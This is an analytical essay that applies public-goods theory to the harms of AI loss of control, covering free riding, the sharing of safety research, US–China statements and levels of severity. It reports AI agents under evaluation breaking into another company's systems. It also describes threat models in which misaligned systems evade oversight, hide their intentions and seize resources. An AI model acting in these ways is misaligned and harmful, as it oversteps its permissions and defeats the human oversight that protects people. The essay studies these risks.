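# Are the harms of misaligned AI non-excludable? Loss of control and the theory of public goods

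## Public goods, public bads and loss of control

A public good is a good that its supplier cannot withhold from anyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Writers on catastrophic risk have applied the idea to preventing a disaster in which people lose control of advanced AI systems. They reason that such a disaster would strike every country. If so, every country benefits when somebody prevents it, including countries that did nothing to help, and each has a reason to leave the work to others. This argument assumes that no country could escape the harm, wherever it is and whatever it spends on protection.

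### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition refers to "active" loss of control, where the systems themselves undermine oversight. In "passive" loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens. Active loss of control is more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

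That definition is strict. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a looser one in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which the UN-appointed experts issued after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct ..." an autonomous system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is closer to the stricter definition, describing systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The choice of definition affects whether the harm is excludable, because a failure that people stop within days may hurt only one company, whereas an irreversible one has far longer to spread. The Panel warns that a local failure could cross national boundaries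 but doesn't claim that it would. Whether the harm is non-excludable probably depends on how severe the failure is.

### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Once Bob has eaten a grain of rice, for example, Sally cannot eat it. A good is excludable if somebody can prevent others from using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the American economist Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" in 1954 as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", which covers only rivalry, and Richard Musgrave proposed exclusion as a criterion in 1959. Textbooks now usually define a public good as one that is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and combining the two criteria gives four kinds of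 good.

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cargo of wheat | Club good: the encrypted military GPS signal, which the United States shares with chosen allies |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish on the high seas | Public good: measures that slow climate change |

Goods can move from one cell to another. Radio broadcasts were once a standard public good because stations could not stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology has since made it possible to lock out people who have not paid. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* notes that the atmosphere and the ozone layer looked non-rivalrous until human activity began to damage them. Exclusion is also a matter of degree. A fence makes trespass harder but not impossible, and the law deters it further. Whether something is non-excludable therefore depends on the technology,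 spending and rules of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a suggestion that some goods are public *because* governments supply them, since nobody has a reason to invent a way of charging for something the state provides free. Something similar could happen with protection from a disaster, because states that trust in prevention have little reason to build their own defences, which leaves the harm harder to escape than it need be.

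### When the thing is a harm

A public bad, the counterpart of a public good, is a harm that nobody within its reach can avoid and that does not lessen for one victim when another suffers it too. Air pollution is the standard example. Non-rivalry applies to harms as readily as to goods. Dumping a shipload of toxic waste is a rivalrous harm, because waste that lands in one country does not land in another. A thinner ozone layer, by contrast, exposes people in Chile to just as much ultraviolet light whether or not it also exposes people in New Zealand.

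Excludability has to be defined differently for harms. The supplier of a good may want to keep users out, but with a harm it is the victim who wants to avoid exposure, and usually nobody controls who is affected. The encyclopedia entry *public good* separates two properties that textbooks tend to merge. Non-excludability means that nobody can withhold a service even from people who refuse to pay for it. "Impossibility of rejection" means that people cannot abstain even if they wish to, as pacifists cannot abstain from the protection of an army. The second property is the relevant one for harms, so a harm is excludable if a potential victim can avoid it while others suffer it, and non-excludable if no potential victim can.

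A good or a harm can also be excludable for some people and non-excludable for others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a parade, which is free to people whose windows overlook the route, while anyone who wants a seat in the stands has to buy a ticket. Similarly, an island may be able to keep out an epidemic by closing its ports, while a country with long land borders may not be able to keep it out. The harm would then be excludable for the island but not for the other country.

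### Reach and equality

In the theory of public goods, something can affect everyone without affecting everyone alike. Samuelson's definition concerns quantities. With a private good, the total *X* is the sum of what individuals consume, so *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … With a collective good, each person consumes the whole, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ = … = *X*. Everyone gets the same amount, but Samuelson let its value vary from person to person. Citizens want different levels of national defence, but all of them live with whatever level the state has produced, and for some its value may be negative. A playground is a public good for families with small children and can be a public bad for the people next door.

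The same holds for a public bad. Suppose every electronic payment network in the world fails for a week. The failure is identical everywhere, but it does much more damage in a country that has nearly given up cash than in one that still uses it. The two countries receive the same quantity of the public bad but value it differently, as in Samuelson's account.

Harm can also differ because less of it arrives in some places. Call the greatest loss that state *i* could suffer *L*ᵢ, and call the share of it that the state would in fact suffer its exposure, *e*ᵢ, a number from 0 to 1. If the disaster has probability *p*, the state's expected loss is

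*p* × *e*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ.

The harm is non-excludable if no state can reduce its exposure to zero. It is equal only if exposure times potential loss, *e*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ, is the same for every state, which is a far stronger condition. Suppose two states could each lose 800, but the first has an exposure of 1 and the second an exposure of one quarter. The disaster reaches both, but the first loses 800 and the second 200, so lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 8 to the first and 2 to the second. Human extinction would put every state's exposure at 1, though governments might still weigh that loss differently. For anything short of extinction, we can infer very little about how evenly a harm would fall from evidence that it would reach every state.

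### Free riding and Samuelson's condition

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two states, A and B. If A pays for it alone, A ends up with 8 − 10 = −2, while B gets 8 without paying because it cannot be excluded from the benefit. If they split the cost equally, each gains 8 − 5 = 3. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 3, 3 | −2, 8 |
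| **A does not pay** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by not paying, whatever B does. If B pays, A gets 8 by not paying instead of 3, and if B does not pay, A gets 0 instead of −2. B faces the same payoffs, so neither pays and both get nothing, although the measure would have given them a combined benefit of 16 at a cost of 10. This is free riding, and game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the two states choosing separately. If they could sign an enforceable contract under which each pays 5 only if the other does too, both would sign, because each would get 3 instead of 0. Such a contract is difficult to enforce between states because there is no government above them to collect the money.

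The case also shows when a public good is worth buying at all. Because both states enjoy the whole of it, their valuations add up, and the purchase makes sense if the sum is greater than the cost: 8 + 8 > 10. Samuelson's condition is the version of this rule for goods that come in larger and smaller amounts. Supply should grow until the combined benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who receives it, just equals the cost of that unit:

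*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*,

where *MB*ᵢ is the marginal benefit to state *i*, the value it places on the next unit, and *MC* is the marginal cost. Say that each unit of safety costs 10, and that successive units are worth 12, 8, 6 and 4 to each state. Together the states should buy three units, worth 24, 16 and 12 to the pair, and stop before the fourth, which is worth only 8. Acting alone, a state would buy the first unit and no more. So free riding need not mean that nobody does anything. Often it means that somebody does a third of what is needed.

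The condition depends only on the sum of the valuations, so 15 and 1 justify the purchase just as well as 8 and 8. But a state that values the measure at 15 will pay the full cost of 10 by itself, while a state that values it at 8 will not. Concentrating the harm on one state can therefore produce more safety than spreading it evenly. If inequality arises because one state has become less exposed and no other has become more so, however, the sum shrinks. If B's exposure falls to a quarter of its original level, the measure is worth only 2 to B, and the total falls to 10, which just covers the cost. If B's exposure falls any further, the measure is not worth buying, however the states divide the bill.

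The condition is also hard to apply because nobody can observe how much each party values the good. In principle, an authority could tax each party in proportion to its marginal benefit, which economists call Lindahl taxation, but a party that expects this has an incentive to understate its benefit. A government that is privately alarmed about AI would therefore have a reason to seem calm when contributions are discussed.

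### Impure public goods and joint products

Few real goods fit the definition exactly. Econlib's *Ch. 4, Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the orthodox version, in which a good is equally available to every member of the community and an extra user costs nothing, "highly restrictive". An impure public good does not fully meet one of the two criteria, or it comes with a private benefit. In the second case, economists speak of joint products, because one activity has both public and private outputs. Closing a coal-fired power station, for example, slows warming for the whole world and also cleans the air of the nearest city.

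Private gains of this kind can prevent free riding. If the safety measure that costs 10 also brings its buyer a private benefit of 3, a state that buys it alone receives 8 + 3 = 11, more than it spends. Some AI safety work plausibly brings such private benefits. A company that guards its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) protects its own property while lowering a danger to everyone. An activity can also profit its owner while creating a risk for everyone else.

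### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

People often describe shared catastrophic risk as a tragedy of the commons, a phrase that CORE Econ reserves for cases like ocean fishing, where open access leads to overuse. In *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, users considered whether the label fits. An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The opening post argued that everyone benefits from a lower risk of human extinction, but that people care more about their own safety than about a stranger's and therefore do too little to reduce the risk. One participant quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had called reductions in existential risk global public goods that the market may undersupply.

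Another participant objected that this describes a lighthouse rather than a pasture. A common pasture is rivalrous, and the standard remedy is to appoint an owner who limits access. One ship's use of a lighthouse doesn't reduce the light available to others, so there is nothing to ration. The difficulty is finding out how much the light is worth and getting someone to pay for it.

One reply defended the commons framing by treating risky behaviour as the resource: if one actor takes more risk, others must take less, or the total will exceed what society finds acceptable. This is ingenious, but the limit is what creates the rivalry. A fish caught by one boat is unavailable to the others whatever the rules are, whereas one developer's risk-taking doesn't stop another from taking the same risk and only makes everyone less safe. Risk becomes scarce once states have agreed on a ceiling and mean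 to keep to it, much as a carbon budget makes the right to emit scarce. No such ceiling exists for AI. A third participant was closer to right in naming existence itself as the resource, which is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and in treating money for safety projects as an ordinary private good.

Safety from a shared catastrophe is therefore a public good, and too little of it is a public-goods problem. The comparison with a commons still holds for the incentive to take risks. Suppose there are two states, and a hasty step in AI development brings 5 to the state that takes it but adds danger that harms each state by 4. A state that takes the step alone gains 1, and the other loses 4. If both take it, each ends at 5 − 8 = −3, but a state that held back alone would end at −4. Herders on an open pasture face the same trap, because each keeps the gain from adding animals while all share the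 harm. The two states that would not pay for the safety measure are also in this trap, but in their case the cost is private and the benefit is shared.

The participants also disagreed about how strong the trap is. One argued that in a typical commons, a herder who holds back among greedy neighbours loses out even if the pasture survives, whereas a person who prevents extinction by extraordinary effort has saved their own life. The reply was that this benefit must be multiplied by the chance that the person's effort makes the difference. For a single person that chance is tiny, so the expected personal reward is negative and people make far less effort than would be best for everyone. This seems right for individuals but is less convincing for a great power, whose spending might improve the odds enough to be in its own interest.

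The choice of label matters somewhat in practice because the remedies differ. Limits on who may build dangerous systems, like the rules of a fishery, exclude people who would impose the risk. Safety research, like the lighthouse, needs money, but people who don't pay can't be excluded from the benefits. Both remedies face a problem that another participant raised. People disagree about which existential risks are real, and a majority that doubts the danger will not vote to penalise those who add to it.

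One of the last comments in the exchange described a measure that fits neither view. A government might use taxes to build shelters for a few chosen people, who would carry on the species after a catastrophe. This would make human extinction less likely, but most of the taxpayers who paid for the shelters would have no place in them.

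## What exactly is being called a public good

Shelters for a chosen few improve the species' odds of survival, a benefit everyone shares, but only a few people get places inside. The term "AI safety" also covers some things that are public goods and some that are not. It can mean a condition of the world in which nobody has lost control of a powerful AI system, or the research, tests, rules, computers and people that help bring that about. People who call AI safety a global public good often don't specify which of these they mean.

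### The outcome and the means

The outcome in which no loss of control occurs comes closest to the definition of a public good. France's safety from a runaway system does not reduce Brazil's, and nobody can withhold that safety from either country if the disaster would reach everyone.

Safety knowledge is also non-rivalrous. A method for detecting deception in a model works just as well for the tenth laboratory as for the first. But its discoverer can keep it secret, so it is excludable until someone publishes it. Publication can easily make it a public good and is hard to undo, so it usually remains one.

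Testing tools are mostly like knowledge, because anyone can copy software. Secret test questions are an exception. Once developers train a model on them, a high score reveals little about the model, and the test loses value for everyone else who relies on it. Such a test is rivalrous, like a fishery, and lasts longer if its owner limits access.

Governance capacity, the ability to write and enforce rules for AI, has both non-rival and rival components. One country can copy another's procedure for reporting incidents without depriving anyone of it, but an inspector who is working at one company cannot inspect another at the same time. Governments can also keep their rules secret, which makes it hard for others to learn from them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a secret system under which the Trump administration in effect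 licenses the most advanced American models.

Compute (the processing power AI work requires) and skilled staff are ordinary private goods. A chip running a safety experiment cannot train a new model at the same time, and its owner can refuse to sell it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

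| | Can someone withhold it? | Does one user leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of control | No, if the disaster would reach everyone | No | Public good |
| Published safety knowledge | No | No | Public good |
| Secret safety knowledge | Yes | No | Club good |
| Open testing software | No | No | Public good |
| Secret test questions | Yes | Yes, if developers train on them | Private good |
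| Written rules and procedures | Only while they are secret | No | Public good once published |
| Inspectors, researchers, compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |

### Seven framings

In March 2025, sixteen researchers from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025). Without recommending a particular policy, they ask whether the public goods framework helps with AI at all, and they find that people have applied it to at least seven things.

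They drew four of these from published statements: technical safety, scientific understanding of AI, governance capability, and "development infrastructure", which means a fair chance for every country to build and use AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested three more: human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. For each, the authors set out what people would gain access to, what they would be free from, and why the good might count as non-rivalrous and non-excludable.

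The seven terms describe different goods. Technical safety and human agency, as the paper defines them, are mainly outcomes. Technical safety means that systems are controllable, and human agency means that people still make meaningful choices. Scientific understanding and governance capability are means. Development infrastructure and beneficial AI systems are largely about sharing the gains from AI, so a country could have plenty of both and still be exposed to a disaster that began elsewhere.

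Some of the arguments for non-excludability are also weak. For technical safety, the authors note that technical standards "can be shared globally", and for development infrastructure they list basic AI capabilities being available to all. But a good is non-excludable only if no one can withhold it, and an owner who can share a standard can usually withhold it too. Elsewhere they write that the framing would imply that safety knowledge should be universally accessible. That is a claim about who should have access, and someone could make the same claim about insulin, which is a private good.

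The paper's most useful idea is to separate the core good from the tools for providing it, which avoids this confusion. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the core good can remain non-excludable even if some of the tools are excludable or rivalrous. This seems right. Vaccination works the same way. A dose of vaccine is a private good, since a company can refuse to sell it and two people can't use the same dose, but everyone benefits once a disease is gone, including people who were never vaccinated.

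The distinction matters because the outcome and the means present different problems. States may free ride on the outcome, each waiting for others to pay for it. With a secret safety technique, somebody has already paid to develop it, and letting another laboratory use it would cost almost nothing. Any use that secrecy prevents is therefore a waste, unless sharing the technique would itself do harm. More money would not solve this problem, because the owner has to be willing to share.

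The paper's definition of AI safety covers not only loss of control but also biased decisions and breaches of privacy, many of which stay inside one country. The paper notes that public goods often begin locally. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to domestic reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards, and aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. The paper suggests that AI safety could too, with national rules as building blocks. (It also considers whether the overall level of safety depends on everyone's effort, the weakest effort or a single breakthrough.) The precedents are reassuring only for harms that start small, because a country can learn from a contaminated shipment of food but may have no second chance after an irreversible loss of control.

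### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

A state might keep a safety technique secret because the technique also makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which safety measures often need advanced capabilities to work, and developing those measures may advance capabilities further. Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Understanding a model better helps people oversee it but might also help them build a more sophisticated and more dangerous one.

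They think some safety work is largely free of this problem, including tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans, and basic shutdown mechanisms. Other safety work is closely tied to capabilities. This includes research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), improvements in reliability, and scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. For example, a more reliable model is safer, but it is also more useful as a product and perhaps as a weapon.

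This gives governments a legitimate reason to withhold safety research, but it also gives companies a reason to advertise their research dishonestly. The paper warns of "safety-washing", where developers describe progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Developers have more incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research if people accept that safety is a public good that deserves subsidy.

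### Does the label let developers off the hook?

The authors also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute responsibility for it. People often treat safety as the duty of leading developers and the states that host them, which puts pressure on a small number of organisations to act. That pressure may weaken if everyone is expected to help supply safety. The label could also discourage companies from doing safety research if they expect to bear the cost and then give away the results.

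This is also unfair to most states, which build no frontier AI (the most advanced systems) but would bear part of any harm and might have to follow safety rules that slow their development. Poorer countries made a similar complaint in the climate negotiations, and negotiators responded by including "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention, the principle that all states have duties but not the same ones.

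On the worry about dilution, Blomquist and colleagues offer no evidence that the label has changed anyone's behaviour, and they list its effect on different groups as a subject for research. The economics doesn't imply dilution either. Clean air is a public good, and governments still fine factories that pollute it. The theory implies that everyone benefits from a reduction in risk, but it leaves open who ought to pay for it. Still, the word "good" suggests a service that somebody provides out of kindness, whereas "public bad" draws attention to whoever is causing the harm. For a risk that a few companies create, "public bad" is probably the better guide to who should pay.

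### Sharing and withholding safety techniques

Blomquist and colleagues argue, optimistically, that advances in interpretability or robustness eventually influence practice across a field with a tradition of open papers and open code, even if intellectual property restricts them for a time. But that tradition is only a custom, and laboratories can abandon it when the stakes rise. The history of nuclear weapons provides some evidence of how rivals treat a safety technique that is both valuable and sensitive.

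The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One involved the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with its enemy, the Soviet Union, in the early 1960s because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. In the 1990s, it declined to share the technology with China. Ding attributes the difference to the technology as well as the politics. A simple safeguard can be shared as an idea, but a complex one requires detailed exchanges between specialists, who need to trust one another and may reveal sensitive information about the weapons.

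So the same government chose to share this kind of safeguard in one case and withhold it in another. If AI is similar, a general principle such as "shut the system down when it shows these signs" will spread easily, but a training method that requires detailed knowledge of how a laboratory builds its models will be much harder to share.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, reaches a compatible result for AI. They looked at whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They found research on verification (ways to check that another party is keeping its commitments) and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation. These areas overlap with the work that Blomquist and colleagues consider separable from capabilities.

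A simple calculation shows when a state would share. Suppose that a state holds a secret technique and that, if others used it, the probability of a disaster would fall by Δ*p*. With exposure *e* and potential loss *L*, publishing is worth Δ*p* × *e* × *L* to that state. Publishing also costs it something: the advantage that it gives up, *A*, and the harm from any capabilities that spread along with the technique, *C*. A self-interested state publishes if

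Δ*p* × *e* × *L* > *A* + *C*.

Suppose again that reducing the probability of disaster by one percentage point is worth 8 to a fully exposed state and 2 to one that is a quarter exposed. If the advantage lost and the capabilities leaked by publishing the technique are together worth 5, the first state publishes it and the second keeps it secret. States are therefore more likely to share safety techniques if they believe they cannot escape the harm.

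The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, made an argument of this kind in September 2026, before planned talks between American and Chinese officials. It proposed that both governments declare research on alignment and control "an existentially important public good" and commit to publishing it. It argued mainly that better control techniques give a country no lasting competitive advantage, while withholding them makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. In the terms above, *A* is close to zero and Δ*p* is large.

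It also suggested that the United States might want to publish some of this research even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could build the techniques into models that anyone can download, which would make those models safer for Americans as well. The proposal covers only alignment and control, and it supports continued vigilance over other American technology.

The argument is persuasive for techniques that only prevent disasters. It is less persuasive for the entangled kind, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also help its owner sell the model. The proposal also implies that control research is excludable. Two governments would have to promise to publish it precisely because they could keep it secret, whereas sharing a stable climate requires no joint declaration.

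### Who makes the claim, and about which good

The best-known version of the claim comes from scientists. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice for the third International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories of the resulting statement, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and wrote that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

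The Venice statement's wording suggests that the public good is safety itself, although Blomquist and colleagues read it as the safety protocols. The signatories base their argument on how far the risks reach, which has no bearing on whether someone can keep a protocol secret. They then recommend means of achieving safety: an international body to coordinate safety authorities, a framework under which developers must show that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and funding for independent research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

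In their recommendations, the signatories suggest that states could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. Markets are excludable, so a state that refuses to contribute to safety could lose access to them, even though nobody can withhold the safety itself. This is a practical answer to free riding, provided the states with the largest markets agree to use it.

Other statements from 2024 use the same vocabulary but differ considerably on what the public good is. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the Manhattan Declaration, signed that September by 21 researchers and policy specialists, mainly treats scientific knowledge as the shared resource. A UN advisory body likewise described pooled scientific knowledge as a global public good, while a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July focused on governance.

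In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the Chinese government called AI itself an "international public good" that could benefit humanity. This use of the term is about access to the technology. It fits a policy of releasing models that anyone can download, and is probably also a complaint about American export controls. Such open access can conflict with safety from loss of control, because a developer cannot take back a released model that proves dangerous.

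Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took a similar position in September 2026, when American AI executives were calling for a slowdown. Guo said that AI development concerned the common welfare of humanity and that spreading "threat narratives" served nobody's interests, as the Chinese-language site 华侨网 reported in *业界大佬齐发声后，研究人员再发警告* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Straits Times opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government could fight much of that harm within its own borders.

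Chinese officials have not dismissed loss of control. Policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The Center for American Progress suspects, though Chinese leaders have not said so, that the Communist Party most fears a runaway system from an American laboratory. If so, China sees itself as exposed to a harm that it cannot prevent alone.

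A stronger warning appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, where an article said that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. It is good evidence that the Party now permits high-level discussion of extinction, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership believes. In any case, human survival is the one outcome that no state could enjoy while others were denied it.

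Four days later, on 20 November, President Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before, and had already agreed at a summit in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account contains neither "guardrails" nor "public good". But Trump warned during the visit that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

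These remarks show that both leaders see some value in saying publicly that they take the risk seriously. They do not show that either believes the harm would fall on both countries equally, or that his own country could not protect itself. Governments can have an incentive to understate their concern when countries discuss who should contribute, but they can also have an incentive to exaggerate it, because an unconcerned government may talk about safety to slow a rival. Actions that give up an advantage, such as publishing a valuable control technique, would be better evidence of what they believe.

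The most specific commitment either side described was narrower than preventing loss of control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Each government can apply that rule to its own forces, and the rule does not limit how powerful a system a company may build. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a lead can defend a country only against harms that the country can keep out.

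## How far the harm reaches at each level of severity

The looser definition of loss of control, which the UN's scientific panel uses, covers everything from a break-in at one company to human extinction, so who could escape the harm may differ at each level of severity.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into three tiers. Local harms affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population over a wide area, but humanity eventually recovers, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Existential harms permanently prevent humanity from reaching its full potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides this last tier into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, because these are different events that require different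 evidence.

Five levels are more useful for a question about states: a contained incident, a disaster in one country, a global catastrophe with many survivors, permanent loss of human control, and extinction. An irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can't rebuild, is the worst case in the third level.

The number of victims is a poor guide to how many borders a harm crosses. A tenth of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, and India and China each have about 1.4 billion, so a disaster could affect that many people within one country. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people and never reached the Americas. Conversely, a fault that slowed every computer on Earth for an hour would reach every country but do little damage.

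### The five levels

A contained incident is one that people stop before it spreads far beyond its first victims. Most states are not exposed to it at all. It is less clear whether harm to one victim reduces the harm to others. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) can't attack a second company while it is busy with the first, but this offers little protection when a developer is running hundreds of agents. Warnings probably matter more, because once the first victim reports a security flaw, other companies can repair it and are less likely to be harmed themselves.

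In a national disaster, AI agents might disable one country's banks or power grid for months. Neighbours would lose trade and might take in refugees, while a distant country with few links to the victim might barely notice. Distance protects a country less if it runs the same software, because whatever disabled the first grid may work on its grid too. Other countries could still send help at this level, but that help is rivalrous, so a second disaster would make the first one worse by drawing some of it away.

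A global catastrophe would probably harm every state, if only through food prices and broken supply chains, but not equally. Among the levels of severity that harm every state, this is the one where losses would differ most. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after severe disruption. A country that grows its own food and can run its power stations by hand might lose a small fraction of what a more dependent country loses.

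Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to get it back. Passive loss of control could lead to it gradually, without an initial disaster, and people might remain alive and even prosperous. Every state would lose its say over the world's future, so in that respect the harm would reach them all, but some have much more influence to lose than others. The United States would lose a great deal, while Tuvalu, which has never had much, would mainly lose the power to run its own affairs. A country that kept people in charge of its courts and army might hold out longer, but probably only while far stronger AI systems elsewhere left it alone.

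Extinction means that no human being is left alive, so every state's exposure to it is 1 by definition. If a few hundred people survived in a bunker in New Zealand, extinction would not have happened.

| Level | Could a state be out of reach? | Does one victim's suffering lessen another's? | How uneven could the harm be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | Yes, and almost all are | Somewhat, because it warns the others | Extremely: a few victims, and no loss for most states |
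| Disaster in one country | Yes, if it has few links to the victim and doesn't share the systems that failed | Rarely, and victims may compete for help | Very |
| Global catastrophe with many survivors | Probably not entirely | Rarely, and victims compete for scarce supplies | Very, depending on how much each state relies on what failed |
| Permanent loss of human control | Not from losing its say over the world's future | No | Somewhat, since living conditions and lost influence could differ |
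| Extinction | No, by definition | No | Exposure is equal, though governments may value the loss differently |

No country could escape an AI-caused extinction, but the same is true of extinction from any cause, such as an asteroid. The real disagreement is about how likely the failure is to end at each of these levels if people lose control of a powerful system.

### The case that nobody could escape

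Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. By superintelligence they mean AI that is far better than humans at almost every mental task. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. In their view, a superintelligence with unintended goals would have its own uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would be able to take them.

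On this view, it makes no difference to a state whether the system's builder is in California or Shenzhen, or whether the state itself is rich, neutral or remote. The middle levels of severity also lose most of their importance, because a system that could defeat one country could soon defeat them all, and a clever one would not reveal itself by causing a local disaster first. Nearly all the probability therefore falls at the top of the severity scale.

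Proposals for an AI treaty rest on a similar but less extreme premise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and lists three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. Checking compliance takes cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and AI-related harms "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries". The review assumes the last reason without arguing for it. Taken literally, it is too strong, because the review also covers fake content and bias, and a biased hiring system in one country doesn't harm job applicants in another.

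Most of the proposals would regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and one would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues favour a single threshold, above which a network of national safety institutes could halt development if the risk were unacceptable. Rules that tighten as systems grow make sense if larger systems can do damage further away. The premise is defensible if it means that borders stop containing the harm above some level of capability, but it doesn't specify that level.

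### The case that many could

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in his Windows on Theory post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago, a state with those weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is poor and isolated. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

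He accepts that a superintelligence with no equals would succeed if it wanted to destroy humanity. But he expects many actors to have such systems, and thinks aligned ones can restrain the others, much as police forces and armies restrain criminals and rogue states. In his simplified picture, intelligence comes in units of computing power that people can devote to attack, defence or ordinary business. Better AI makes each unit more effective for both attackers and defenders. It may help attackers more, but he thinks this advantage has limits, so the world stays about as safe as it is now as long as defenders have a large enough lead.

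Barak also thinks that the difficulty of an attack can grow faster than its size. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing as many in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. Aligned systems would tend to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give governments time to prepare. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments can impose harsh measures quickly.

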